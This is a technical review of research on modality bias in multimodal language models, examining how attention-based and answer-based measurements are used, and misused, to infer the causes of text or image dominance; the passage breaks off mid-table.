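# Visualising how images and text interact in multimodal transformers to find the causes of modality bias

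## What modality bias is and what it would take to find its cause

A multimodal large language model (MLLM) is a language model that also takes images, audio or video as input. People use these models to describe photographs, read charts and answer questions about pictures. Modality bias occurs when a model relies on one kind of input more than the task warrants and fails to use evidence from another. Typically, the model answers based on the text of the question even though the image shows something else.

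*Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tests that case. One question asks for the tall animal with the longest neck in the picture. Most people would guess a giraffe without looking, but the picture may show an elephant or a camel. Each of the 300 questions followed a sentence hinting at the obvious answer and came with three pictures, one that fit that answer and two that contradicted it. On the contradicting pictures, people were right 98% of the time. GPT-4o, a leading model at that point, reached 66%, and the smaller open model LLaVA-1.5-13B reached 35%. In some cases LLaVA repeated the hinted answer but gave the correct one once the researchers deleted the hint, so it could use the picture but had followed the text instead.

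A model's language prior is what it would answer from its knowledge of language and the world, without the image. Newer models still fall back on prior knowledge. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on pictures of familiar things with parts added or removed, such as a rabbit with four ears. Average accuracy at counting the parts fell from 91.6% on ordinary pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones.

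### How image and text meet inside the model

Most MLLMs join a vision encoder to a language model by way of a small connecting network, the projector. The encoder cuts the picture into square patches, for instance 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. Further layers then adjust each vector in the light of the others, as Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, explains in a textbook account. The projector maps the results into the space of vectors that the language model uses for pieces of text. From there on the model handles both kinds in the same way. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a combined sequence in which the image comes first and the text follows:

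$$(p_1, \ldots, p_m, \; w_1, \ldots, w_n)$$

Each $p$ is an image token, the vector for one patch, and each $w$ is a text token, the vector for a word or part of a word. The encoder in that work cuts each 336-pixel-wide picture into 14-pixel patches, which makes 24 × 24 = 576 image tokens. A question may have a dozen text tokens.

The language model, also called the decoder, passes this sequence through a stack of layers and writes its answer one token at a time. Tokens exchange information through attention:

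$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

For every token, the layer computes a query, a key and a value vector, using matrices learned in training. To update a token, the layer multiplies the token's query by the key of each token available to it, to score how well they match. Dividing the scores by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the key vectors, keeps them in a workable range. The softmax then raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, which gives attention weights that lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The layer adds up the value vectors in those proportions. If a word scores 2, an image patch scores 1, and there are no other tokens, the word gets a weight of 0.73 and the patch 0.27. These weights are shares in the mixture of value vectors, not in the final answer. Each layer runs many of these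 computations in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own matrices and weights.

A mask stops each token from attending to later ones, so when the image comes first, the question's tokens can attend to the image tokens but not the reverse. Order can also affect the outcome. In *Tri-PvP* (2026), a test with contradictory images, audio and text, Qwen2.5 tended to follow whichever input came last before the question, but Gemma 4 did not.

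Some models keep image tokens out of the text sequence. *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026) describes a decoder with 48 layers, 36 of which run self-attention over the text alone. The other 12 run cross-attention, with queries from text tokens and keys and values from image tokens. Böhle, Royer and colleagues (2025) describe the trade-off in *CASA*. A shared sequence lets image and text draw on each other fully, but memory and computation grow fast with many images or long video. Cross-attention avoids much of that growth.

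The design also determines what an attention plot can show. In a shared sequence, one softmax covers both image and text tokens, so a plot can show what share of the weight falls on text. In a cross-attention layer, the softmax covers only image tokens, so their weights add up to 1 however little the image affects the answer. MOSS-VL controls the image's influence partly through gates, which are learned numbers that scale the output of these layers and start training at zero. The image could therefore have almost no effect on the answers of a model like this, even if its cross-attention weights looked normal.

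### From a definition to something measurable

Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs are Deeply Affected by Modality Bias*, put the idea of modality bias into a formula. They write $C(M)$ for the contribution of a modality $M$, meaning one kind of input, and define an imbalance ratio:

$$\Delta_{\text{modality}} = \frac{C(M_{\text{dominant}})}{C(M_{\text{underutilized}})}$$

A high value means a strong bias. According to a footnote, the definition is "for better illustration of modality bias, not for calculating".

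The caution is warranted because the ratio is undefined until someone chooses how to measure $C$. *Can VLMs Actually See and Read?* (Sim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys several ways to do this. One method masks random combinations of image and text tokens and records how much the probability of the answer changes. Another shuffles the images among the test questions and records the loss of accuracy. The simplest method withholds the image. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), open models answered the basic questions correctly 40–69% of the time with the image and 5–9% without it, so on this measure the image contributes nearly everything. But withholding the question would presumably reduce accuracy just as much, so the ratio would be near 1 even for a model that overlooks much of what is in the image.

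Zheng and colleagues also add the separate contributions to get a total, which leaves out any effect that image and text have only together. For example, suppose the pictures show either a red ball or a blue ball, and the questions are "Is the ball red?" and "Is the ball blue?" Neither the picture nor the question alone gives any information about whether the answer is yes or no, but together they determine it. This joint effect is the cross-modal interaction, and a model needs it to answer visual questions properly.

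Heavy use of text is also not a fault in itself. The text contains the question, so a model needs it to determine what to report about the picture. Sometimes the question even calls for prior knowledge. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses pictures of everyday objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. A model should answer "blue" when asked what colour the strawberry in the picture is, but "red" when asked what colour a strawberry usually is. Answering "red" would show bias only if the question were about the strawberry in the picture. Pictures can also be a distraction. Sim and colleagues cite a study in which people sorted Japanese Wikipedia pages by topic and found that the images tended to mislead them.

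A test for modality bias needs a standard for what the task warrants. Researchers usually get one by constructing a modality conflict, in which text and image support different answers and the question makes clear which of them counts. The bias can favour either modality. Text dominance, or bias towards text, has had most of the attention, but Gemma 4 showed a strong bias towards images in *Tri-PvP*.

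### The call to look inside

Zheng and colleagues propose explainable AI, a family of methods for making a model's inner workings understandable, as one direction for future work. They write that earlier researchers looked for reasons for modality bias but offered opinions "from the phenomenon level". They meant that those researchers observed which inputs led to which answers and inferred a cause, but did not examine the computation in between. They suggest, among other things, visualising how the modalities interact inside the model.

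Results from *V-FAT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) show why a model's answers alone can't fully explain its bias. *V-FAT* separates two sources of text bias: associations from training data, tested with odd pictures and neutral questions, and compliance with the user, tested with ordinary pictures and a prompt containing a false claim. On open-ended questions about the odd pictures, GPT-5.1 and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL scored almost the same, 68.5% and 67.9%. Against the false prompts, GPT-5.1 scored 78.5% and Qwen2.5-VL 40.4%. The first test alone would have made the two models look equally biased. Even together, the scores don't show where in either model the false prompt overrides the picture.

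Visualising a model's internals does not by itself show what causes modality bias, though. In *Decoding the Multimodal Maze*, Kibria, Lafond and Arslan (2025) reviewed 55 publications on explaining attention-based models, most of them from 2020 to early 2024. Attention-based techniques were the most common, and they often missed part of the interaction between modalities. The reviewers also found little consistency in how researchers evaluated explanations.

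### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Suppose a model counts two ears on the rabbit with four. An explanation might make any of these claims:

1. The model's outputs show a bias.
2. Something inside the model varies with the bias.
3. Changing that thing changes the bias.
4. Training produced that thing for a given reason.

Papers often slip from one kind of claim to the next within a paragraph. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) object to this habit in language model research generally. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of evidence, which has associations at the bottom, interventions in the middle, and counterfactuals (what would have happened in a particular case) at the top. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the rung above. The rabbit experiment is a convenient case for applying the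 ladder because Alzahrani and colleagues looked first at answers, then at attention weights, and then intervened.

Wrong answers alone do not establish a bias in the outputs, since the model may be bad at counting or the picture may be unclear. Alzahrani and colleagues found that people counted correctly on 97.5% of the altered pictures, so the pictures were clear. The models gave the usual number (two ears, four legs) for 39.1% of the altered pictures and some other wrong number for only 11.4%. Poor counting would have scattered the errors more widely. These results are good evidence of a bias, but they do not show what inside the models causes it.

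To show that something inside the model varies with the bias, a researcher has to measure it over many inputs and compare biased with unbiased answers. Alzahrani and colleagues measured how much attention the last token before the answer gave to the altered parts of the picture. This attention was 35.2% higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones in Qwen3-VL-8B, and 19.6% higher in Gemma-3-4B. But altered parts that are large and distinct, such as big ears, might both draw more attention and be easier to count, so attention and accuracy could rise together without one causing the other. Joshi and colleagues give a similar example. A layer's values may predict whether a model will refuse a request even if the layer doesn't compute the refusal, because something earlier may cause both the values and the refusal.

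Attribution methods score each input or internal component for its contribution to an output. These scores need checking for the same reason. A score is faithful if it matches what the output depended on. Researchers usually test this by changing the input or component and seeing whether the output changes and by how much.

Only an intervention can show that changing an input or component changes the bias. Ablation removes or neutralises an input or component and records how the output changes. Activation patching copies an internal value from one run of the model into another, say from a run on a picture of an ordinary rabbit into a run on a picture of one with four ears. Alzahrani and colleagues used a milder intervention, adding $\log \alpha$ to the attention scores of the altered parts of the picture in selected heads. They set $\alpha$ to 2 or 3, which doubles or triples those parts'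 weight before the softmax divides by the total. In some versions they also blocked attention to the rest of the picture. Across 14 open models, accuracy rose by 3.3 points and the rate of biased answers fell by 4.0 points.

That effect is real but small, and it is the best result from 12 settings for each model, which the researchers present as an upper bound. A sentence in the prompt warning that some images were altered raised accuracy by 4.3 points across all 16 models, without directly changing the attention weights. Too little attention to the ears therefore seems to explain part of the bias, but most of it has some other source, or at least was not removed by adjusting the attention weights.

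Interventions can also mislead. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, warned in her 2023 essay *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient, that altering a model's internals can put it in conditions it wasn't trained for. The model may then behave erratically whether or not the altered part mattered. A convincing experiment therefore includes a control, in which a comparable part elsewhere in the model is altered to the same degree, and a check that the model's other abilities survive.

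Experiments on a finished model cannot show why training produced its modality bias. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra distinguishes how a model works from why it works that way. Her example is neurons in image classifiers that respond to a single class, such as cats. These neurons look essential, but when researchers kept them from forming during training, performance improved.

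Her essay *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* discusses attention heads in BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words. Some of these heads link words that belong together grammatically, such as a verb and its subject. Removing them hurt the model more than removing others, which suggests that they matter. But across 25 separately trained copies, Saphra and her co-workers found no significant correlation between the strength of this pattern and grammatical ability. They then tracked the model during training and saw the pattern appear abruptly after about 20,000 steps, with a jump in grammatical ability right after it. Finally, they altered the training, which is the kind of experiment needed to support a claim about origins. Grammatical ability stayed poor throughout when they suppressed the pattern and came sooner when they encouraged it.

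Work on modality bias seldom has the evidence needed to identify its cause. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) added brand names and similar labels to altered pictures, such as the word "Adidas" to a logo with four stripes. Counting accuracy fell by a further 2 to 6 points, which they took as confirmation that the bias comes from the text the models trained on. Alzahrani and colleagues replaced the subject's name in the question with a general word, such as "animal" for "parrot", and almost nothing changed, so they attributed the bias to the vision side. These results are compatible because one experiment added a name to the picture and the other removed a name from the question. But neither can show where the models learned that the Adidas logo has three stripes or that parrots have two legs, since a written name could just as well trigger something learned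 from captioned photographs.

Zheng and colleagues also trace modality bias to unbalanced training data, language components stronger than the vision components, and training objectives that favour text. They support all three claims by comparing trained models' answers with and without the image.

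## Inferring causes from a model's answers alone

Zheng and colleagues drew their three causes of modality bias from a review of earlier work. As evidence for these causes, they withheld part of a model's input and compared its answers. Tests like this are popular because they need no access to the model's internals. But several causes can produce the same pattern of answers, so these tests can't always identify the one responsible.

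### The blank-image experiment

The questions came from MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of 1,730 college-level multiple-choice problems about charts, diagrams, maps and other pictures. Zheng and colleagues gave them to the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL models. The accuracies below are for the four-option version of the benchmark, with the models answering directly instead of reasoning in writing first.

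| Input | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| Question and picture | 48.32% | 57.80% |
| Question and a white picture | 34.91% | 40.17% |
| Picture only | 28.73% | 27.23% |

The 7B model scored 34.86% with a black picture and 34.97% with random noise in place of the white picture, so the kind of blank made almost no difference. The researchers then counted how often the 7B model chose the same option under two conditions, and they attributed each of the three results to a cause. They wrote that the case study "further illustrated and proved" the three factors.

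| Conditions compared | Same answer | Expected if unrelated | Cause they tied it to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full input, question only | 56.53% | 28.1% | Language component stronger than vision component |
| Full input, picture only | 27.17% | 26.2% | Unbalanced training data |
| Question only, picture only | 26.76% | 25.5% | Training objectives that fail to balance the two |

The third column is not in their paper, but it follows from the accuracies. Suppose a model is right with probability $a$ under one condition and $b$ under another, the two sets of answers have nothing to do with each other, and wrong answers fall evenly on the three wrong options. The answers then match with probability

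$$ab + \frac{(1-a)(1-b)}{3}$$

Two of the three agreement figures differ from this baseline by about a point or less, which is roughly the sampling error for 1,730 questions. They show little more than that the picture-only answers were close to random guesses.

The low score probably comes from the prompt, which the paper gives as "Based on the provided images, please answer the question." The prompt contains no question, so the model apparently had to answer one it had never seen. *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that random choice scores 24.9% on the four-option version and that always choosing the most frequent option scores 27.8%. The 7B model scored 28.73%, less than a point above the second figure. Even an unbiased model would do no better without the question, so the low score is not evidence of bias, let alone of unbalanced training data.

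The 56.53% is different because it is twice the rate that unrelated answers would give. In 456 of the 978 matching cases the model was right both times, and in 522 it made the same mistake both times. Some of this reliance on text is legitimate. One question in an older benchmark, MMMU, asked for the stages of a viral infection labelled in a figure, and a text-only model got it right by picking the option that listed the stages in their usual order. Yue and colleagues built MMMU-Pro by filtering MMMU, but they removed a question only if at least three of four text-only models answered it correctly in more than half of ten attempts. Questions that only two of the four could answer therefore stayed in, and the researchers acknowledge that the options still contained hints.

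The mistakes that a model repeats without the image look more like bias, but they can have other causes. A student who can't understand a circuit diagram will guess from the wording, and will make the same guess with the diagram covered. The model may have failed to detect the relevant detail, detected it but ignored it, or lacked the subject knowledge to use it.

Even if the 56.53% does reflect bias, any of the three proposed causes could have produced it: a strong language component, training data full of questions that can be answered from the text alone, or an objective that rewards a correct answer however the model reaches it. Zheng and colleagues describe all three as pushing models towards text.

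Two of the paper's own results also fit poorly with its explanation. When the 7B model reasoned in writing before answering, agreement between its full-input and question-only answers fell to 43.64%, although question-only accuracy barely changed. (The paper mistakenly describes agreement as over half under both ways of answering.) The training data, components and objective were the same in both cases, so something else caused the 13-point drop. Perhaps longer answers have more room to diverge. The larger model also gained more from the picture than the smaller one, 17.6 points against 13.4. If a stronger language component crowded out the picture, we would expect the larger model to gain less. This second result is weak evidence, because the two models may differ in more than the size of the language component. To separate the causes, someone would have to vary one of them in training and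 hold the others fixed.

The experiment does establish that the picture matters to this model. Blanking it lowered the score by 13.4 points and changed the answer to 752 of the 1,730 questions.

### Preference and certainty in one ratio

A modality conflict avoids some of these problems because the question stays in place and the text and image support different answers. The usual summary is the text-following ratio, the share of answers that follow the text among those that follow either source. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Modalities Conflict* that this ratio mixes how certain the model is about each source with which source it favours when it is equally certain about both.

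They made pictures of coloured shapes with text that contradicted them, and varied the difficulty of each separately. A red square could be large and plain, or small and partly hidden among other shapes. The text could call it blue outright or say that it shared its colour with a morpho butterfly's wings. The researchers first gave the model each source alone and measured the entropy of its answer, which is low when one word gets nearly all the probability and high when several words share it. From the entropies for text, $H_t$, and vision, $H_v$, they calculated a relative uncertainty:

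$$\Delta H = \frac{2(H_t - H_v)}{H_t + H_v}$$

Entropies of 0.2 for the text and 0.6 for the picture give $\Delta H = -1$, so the model is more certain about the text. In all six models tested, from the LLaVA and Qwen families, the probability of following the text fell steadily as $\Delta H$ rose. A model's balance point is the value of $\Delta H$ at which it followed text and picture equally often. A negative balance point indicates a preference for vision, since the text has to be easier than the picture before the model will follow it half the time.

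The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. Qwen2-VL followed the picture more often than Qwen2.5-VL, so by the usual ratio it leaned more towards vision. But more of these particular pictures were easy for it. Qwen2.5-VL had the more negative balance point and kept following the picture even when the text was considerably easier for it, so its preference for vision was stronger despite its lower ratio.

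The balance point is an improvement, but it is also based on outputs. It relies on entropy, which measures how sure a model is, and a model may be surer of text than it should be. That overconfidence would make the text look easier than it is, and the measured preference would leave out some of the bias. The balance point also doesn't show where a preference comes from.

Zhang and colleagues also looked inside the models by converting each layer's values into the answer the model would give if it stopped at that layer. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, this provisional answer switched between the two sources 1.43 times on average near the balance point and 0.71 times elsewhere. They present the switching as the mechanism behind the model's indecision, but they did not test this by intervening on it. The switching could instead be a side effect of the model assigning similar probabilities to the two answers.

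### Emotion errors and a stand-in model

Errors carry more information than accuracy, because there are many ways to be wrong. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based phenomenological characterization of cross-modal bias in multimodal models*, drew graphs of the errors that Qwen2.5-Omni and Gemma 3n made in recognising emotions. Each model judged 7,442 clips from CREMA-D, each showing one of 91 actors speaking with one of six emotions. The models judged the clips from face and voice together, from the face with the sound silenced, and from the voice with blank video frames. Each arrow in the graphs runs from the emotion the actor intended to the one the model named, and is thicker the more often the model made that error.

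For both models, the graph for face and voice looked much like the graph for the face alone. Gemma 3n tended very strongly to answer "neutral" when it had only the voice, but this tendency almost disappeared when it also had the face. The researchers also forbade certain answers in the prompt. When "neutral" was forbidden and the face was available, Qwen2.5-Omni mainly answered "happy" instead, so its errors followed an order of preference. The researchers conclude that video suppresses the influence of audio and that adding a modality can reinforce the dominance of another.

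They compared the graphs by eye, however, without measuring their similarity. More importantly, it may be reasonable to rely more on the face, since human raters recognised the intended emotion in CREMA-D 40.9% of the time from the voice, 58.2% from the face and 63.6% from both. Someone who weighed the two sensibly would also make errors closer to those from the face alone than to those from the voice alone. The preference for "neutral" is a bias towards an answer, not towards a modality. A fairer test would use clips with a mismatched face and voice, chosen so that the voice was the better guide.

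"Phenomenological" in the title refers to the philosophy of Edmund Husserl and his successors, which Kim and colleagues take as a reason to study the physical quantities inside a model. The error graphs contain no such quantities, and in Zheng's terms they are observations at the phenomenon level. To get at the dynamics, the researchers built a surrogate, a simpler system meant to behave like a transformer in the relevant respects. It consists of two groups of 50 oscillators, $X$ and $Y$, one for each modality. Each oscillator is like a clock hand with an angle $\theta$. For oscillator $i$ in group $X$, the angle changes as follows:

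$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = \sum_{j \in X} K_{ij}\,a_{ij}\sin(\theta_j-\theta_i) + \sum_{j \in Y} K'_{ij}\,a'_{ij}\sin(\theta_j-\theta_i) + h_i\, s(t)\sin\theta_i$$

The first sum pulls the oscillator towards the angles of others in its own group and stands for self-attention. The second pulls it towards the other group and stands for cross-attention. The numbers $a$ determine which oscillators have a link, and the last term feeds in the group's signal $s(t)$ with a random strength $h_i$. The strength of each pull within the group is

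$$K_{ij} = K_0\,\frac{e^{\beta_{\text{self}}\cos(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}{\sum_{k \in X} e^{\beta_{\text{self}}\cos(\theta_i-\theta_k)}}$$

This is the softmax from the attention formula, with the closeness of two angles in place of the match between a query and a key. $K'$ has the same form but uses $\beta_{\text{cross}}$ and sums over the other group. The two $\beta$ values set how strongly an oscillator favours others at similar angles. When $\beta$ is zero, an oscillator weights all the others equally, so a low $\beta_{\text{cross}}$ makes the influence between the groups indiscriminate but does not remove it.

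The surrogate had to predict $z$ in the Lorenz system, a simplified model of air convection with three linked quantities, $x$, $y$ and $z$. The system is chaotic, so tiny differences grow until the future becomes unpredictable. Group $X$ received $x$ and group $Y$ received $y$. The researchers fitted a linear formula to estimate $z$ from the oscillators' angles over 30 units of time, then tested it on the next 50. With both $\beta$ values at 0.0001, the estimate relied mostly on $x$ and was poor. With both at 1, the two groups contributed equally and the estimate was at its best. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that adequate attention levels are crucial for preventing multimodal bias.

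There is a problem with how the paper defines the contributions. Writing $E$ for the prediction error with a given set of oscillators, the contribution of group $\sigma$ is

$$\phi(\sigma) = \frac{-(E_{X \cup Y} - E_\sigma) - (E_\sigma - E_\emptyset)}{2}$$

In the printed formula, $E_\sigma$ cancels out, which leaves $(E_\emptyset - E_{X \cup Y})/2$ for both groups. Their values would therefore be equal at every setting, but the published plot shows large differences, so the formula is probably a misprint. The standard method, the Shapley value, averages what a group contributes alone and what it adds to the other group, so the first bracket should contain the other group's error.

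Even with the formula corrected, the result is about oscillators, and nobody measured anything corresponding to $\beta$ in Qwen2.5-Omni or Gemma 3n, or changed it to see whether their errors became more balanced. The surrogate also omits two features that may well matter. It applies a separate softmax to each group, whereas most MLLMs use one shared sequence, in which the modalities compete for weight within a single softmax. Only its final linear formula is fitted, so it can't reproduce a bias that a model acquires as training adjusts its attention.

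A surrogate can show that a mechanism is possible and suggest what to test. Here the obvious test is to sharpen the attention between modalities in one of the real models and redraw the error graphs. The researchers say that a complete understanding of how the bias arises will need future work, and that the bias need not be inevitable.

### Photographs, statements and order

*Tri-PvP* shows how much a measured bias can depend on the design of the test. Each of its 8,000 items combines an image, a sound and a sentence that point to three different answers, such as a cat, a sheep and a cow, with a question that favours none of them. Five models were each tested on four versions, and in 18 of the 20 cases they most often followed the image alone. This does not necessarily contradict the text dominance that Zheng and colleagues describe, because the text in their experiment was the question itself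 rather than one of three conflicting inputs.

The researchers made the four versions because most tests do not separate the modality from the kind of evidence. Images tend to be photographs, while text can only make statements, so a model that trusts photographs over statements will appear biased towards images. They therefore replaced some photographs with pictures of a written sentence and some recordings with a spoken one. With speech as the sound, Qwen2.5-Omni followed the image alone in 49.7% of cases when it was a photograph and in 12.7% when it was a written sentence. Gemma 4, by contrast, followed sound more often when it was a statement. With a photograph as the image, it followed speech in 25.4% of cases and real recordings in 0.9%.

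The order of the inputs had effects just as large. These are the rates at which the two models followed a written image that competed with speech and text:

| Position of the image | Qwen2.5-Omni | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12.2% | 75.9% |
| Middle | 15.9% | 17.4% |
| Last | 44.0% | 46.1% |

A researcher who always put the image first would conclude that Gemma 4 had an extreme image bias and Qwen2.5-Omni hardly any. With the image last, the two models would look alike. Averaging over all six orders gives 46.5% for Gemma 4 and 24.0% for Qwen2.5-Omni, a much smaller difference than in the first row.

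The researchers suggest that the bias arises because vision encoders learn mainly to capture what a scene looks like, while many audio encoders start out learning to transcribe speech. They call this a hypothesis, and they did not test it by swapping or retraining an encoder. They also fitted simple classifiers to the models' internal values. From the first two layers on, these classifiers could usually predict better than chance whether an answer would follow a given modality. This is evidence that something inside the models varies with the bias, though the classifiers may be detecting how recognisable a particular picture is.

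Their attempted remedy, contrastive decoding, changed the scores from which the model picks each next token. They multiplied the scores it gave with only the sound and the question by one and a half, then subtracted half the scores it gave with the full input. In Gemma 4, image-following on written images with speech fell from 74.9% to 38.8%. Text-following rose in every version of the test, by up to 13.5 points. But the subtraction penalises whatever the model favours with the full input, which was mostly the image, so some drop in image-following was almost guaranteed. That drop doesn't reveal why the model favoured the image.

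### Good scores on damaged pictures

High accuracy can also mislead. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. When they deleted a random 75% of the image tokens before these reached the language model, accuracy fell by only about 3%.

Lan and colleagues list three possible explanations for why the models can still answer after image tokens are deleted: the tokens may repeat one another's information, a rough impression of the scene may be enough for these questions, or regularities in language may supply the answer. They also note that the vision encoder mixes information between patches before the deletion, so the remaining tokens may still contain some information from the deleted ones. The models may therefore use the picture more than the result suggests.

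Damaging the picture itself did more harm, as these accuracies on POPE show:

| Picture | Qwen3-VL-32B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 96% | 94% |
| 75% blacked out | 81% | 76% |
| 75% noise | 60% | 72% |
| None | 50% | 50% |

Lan and colleagues consider the losses small for such severe damage, but this is debatable because guessing gives about 50% on yes-or-no questions. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 46 points above that level with intact pictures and only 10 points above it with heavy noise. Its score fell less on two other benchmarks, from 90% to 73% on A-OKVQA and from 92% to 81% on MME. The claim that models hardly need the picture is best supported by the results for deleted tokens, but mixing between patches also makes those results the hardest to interpret.

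The most informative result is in the last row of the table, where accuracy on POPE fell to chance without a picture. If regularities in language were enough to answer POPE's questions, accuracy would have stayed high, so language can't be the whole explanation. A model's answers can rule out one of two explanations whenever the two predict different answers.

In a further experiment, the researchers took pictures that contained the object in question and replaced it with something unrelated, so that the correct answer became no. The models still answered yes in 27% to 63% of cases. They also leaned more towards yes than they did with no picture, so the rest of the scene was contributing. For example, a baseball field apparently suggests a glove even when the glove has been removed. This is a kind of prior, but the picture triggers it, so a remedy that simply made the model give more weight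 to the whole image might strengthen it.

Comparing answers can establish that an input matters, measure a bias under stated conditions and rule out some explanations, but it can't distinguish between explanations that predict the same answers. For example, deleting image tokens would leave accuracy unchanged if the tokens were redundant, or if the model needed only a rough impression of the scene. Telling these apart requires finding out which image tokens the model uses and what information they carry.

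## Counting how much attention text and image tokens receive

Attention weights seem to show directly which tokens a model uses, and the model computes them on every run, so a researcher only has to save them and add them up. *When Language Overrules* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026) did this for models that take images, video, audio, time series or graphs alongside text. It found text dominance almost everywhere and attributed it to surplus tokens in the other modalities, the way a model combines its inputs, and tasks that depend on written instructions. But the paper's main index divides attention by the number of tokens, so it can rise while text is losing attention.

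### Two indices of attention per token

Let $A_T$ be the share of attention that the generated tokens give to the text in the input, and $A_O$ the share they give to the other input, such as an image, so that the two add up to 1. Let $|T|$ and $|O|$ be the numbers of text and other tokens. The Modality Dominance Index (MDI) is the attention per text token divided by the attention per non-text token:

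$$\mathrm{MDI} = \frac{A_T/|T|}{A_O/|O|}$$

The Attention Efficiency Index (AEI) divides text's share of the attention by its share of the tokens:

$$\mathrm{AEI} = \frac{A_T}{|T|/(|T|+|O|)}$$

Both equal 1 when every token gets the same weight. Wu and colleagues call any MDI above 1 text dominance and write that the MDI shows "which modality ultimately governs the generation process".

Suppose an input has 20 text tokens and 600 image tokens, and the image gets 60% of the attention. Each text token then gets 2% on average and each image token 0.1%, so the MDI is 20. Text makes up 3.2% of the tokens and gets 40% of the attention, so the AEI is 12.4. Both indices indicate strong text dominance even though the image gets most of the attention.

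In a similar real case from the revised paper, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave 54% of its attention to a microscope picture and correctly identified the hair-like cilia in it, with an MDI of 2.3.

The researchers averaged the indices over the first two, middle two and last two layers of each model. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on the MMMU-Pro questions, the MDI rose from 2.26 in the early layers to 21.12 in the middle and 33.10 in the late ones. The highest late-layer value in the main comparison was 157.53, for VideoLLaMA3-7B on video. GraphGPT-7B, which processes networks of linked items, was the exception. Its late-layer MDI was 0.20, so the average graph token received five times as much attention as the average text token.

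*Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?* (2026) measured attention per token in every layer, using prompts with four worked examples. It reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B favoured text throughout, but Gemma-3-12B alternated between layers that favoured text and layers that favoured images. In a model like Gemma, a result for the middle stage based on only two layers could depend on which two the researcher picked.

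Wu and colleagues present the AEI as a separate measure of efficiency, but it uses the same attention shares and token counts as the MDI. For a single input, the two values together are enough to recover text's total share of the attention:

$$A_T = \frac{\mathrm{MDI} - \mathrm{AEI}}{\mathrm{MDI} - 1}$$

In the example above, this gives (20 − 12.4)/19, or 40%. Applying the formula to the published late-layer averages gives rough estimates of the totals behind them:

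| Model and input | MDI | AEI | Estimated share of attention on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA3-7B, video | 157.53 | 76.26 | 52% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, images | 17.37 | 4.23 | 80% |
| ChatTS-14B, time series | 3.52 | 1.37 | 85% |
| GraphGPT-7B, graphs | 0.20 | 0.90 | 88% |

Ranking the models by the share of attention they give to text reverses the order given by MDI. The video model has the most extreme text dominance by MDI, but it gives nearly half its attention to the video. GraphGPT, the one exception to text dominance by MDI, gives almost all of its attention to text. The video model's MDI is so high mainly because a video produces a very large number of tokens, while GraphGPT's is low because its graphs produced few.

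These estimates treat averages over many inputs as if they came from one, and some of the published pairs are inconsistent. For a single input with an MDI above 1, the AEI can't be larger than the MDI, but the 2025 version gives Qwen2.5-VL-7B an early-layer MDI of 2.26 and an AEI of 14.24. Either one of these figures is an error or the researchers averaged the two indices differently. They interpret the AEI's later fall to 1.42 as a loss of efficiency, which is hard to accept until someone explains the 14.24.

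### Whether extra tokens dilute attention

The main explanation in the paper is attention dilution. An image or a video becomes hundreds or thousands of tokens, many of them redundant, and according to Wu and colleagues this spreads the attention thin. To test the idea, they kept the text fixed and repeated the non-text tokens five or ten times. These are the late-layer MDIs:

| Model | Original | 5 copies | 10 copies |
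|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | 1.16 | 6.73 | 8.70 |
| ChatTS-14B | 3.52 | 9.28 | 16.25 |
| GraphGPT-7B | 0.20 | 0.69 | 1.35 |

Copying adds tokens without adding information, so it tests how the number of tokens affects the index, and the effect is clear. But the softmax does not produce this effect in the way the word "dilution" suggests.

Take one attention head and one query, and let $s$ be a token's score before the softmax. Let $Z_T$ be the sum of $e^{s}$ over the text tokens and $Z_O$ the sum over the image tokens. If there are $c$ copies of every image token and the scores stay the same, the image's sum becomes $cZ_O$ and its number of tokens becomes $c|O|$. The MDI is then

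$$\mathrm{MDI} = \frac{Z_T}{|T|\,(Z_T + cZ_O)} \bigg/ \frac{cZ_O}{c|O|\,(Z_T + cZ_O)} = \frac{Z_T/|T|}{Z_O/|O|}$$

The softmax denominator, $Z_T + cZ_O$, and $c$ both cancel in the ratio of attention per image token to attention per text token. Copying reduces the weight on each image token and each text token by the same factor, so this ratio stays the same, although the image's total share increases. *Look Closer, Look Back, or Wait for Agentic Streaming Video Understanding* (2026) uses the same algebra for a different purpose. Adding frames from earlier in a video enlarges the denominator, which takes attention away from both the current scene and the text.

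Averaging over heads changes the result. With the same 20 text tokens and 600 image tokens, if one head gives the image 90% of its attention and another gives it 10%, the average is an even split between image and text, and the MDI is 30.

| | Image share, first head | Image share, second head | Average text share | MDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 10% | 50% | 30 |
| 5 copies | 97.8% | 35.7% | 33.2% | 75 |

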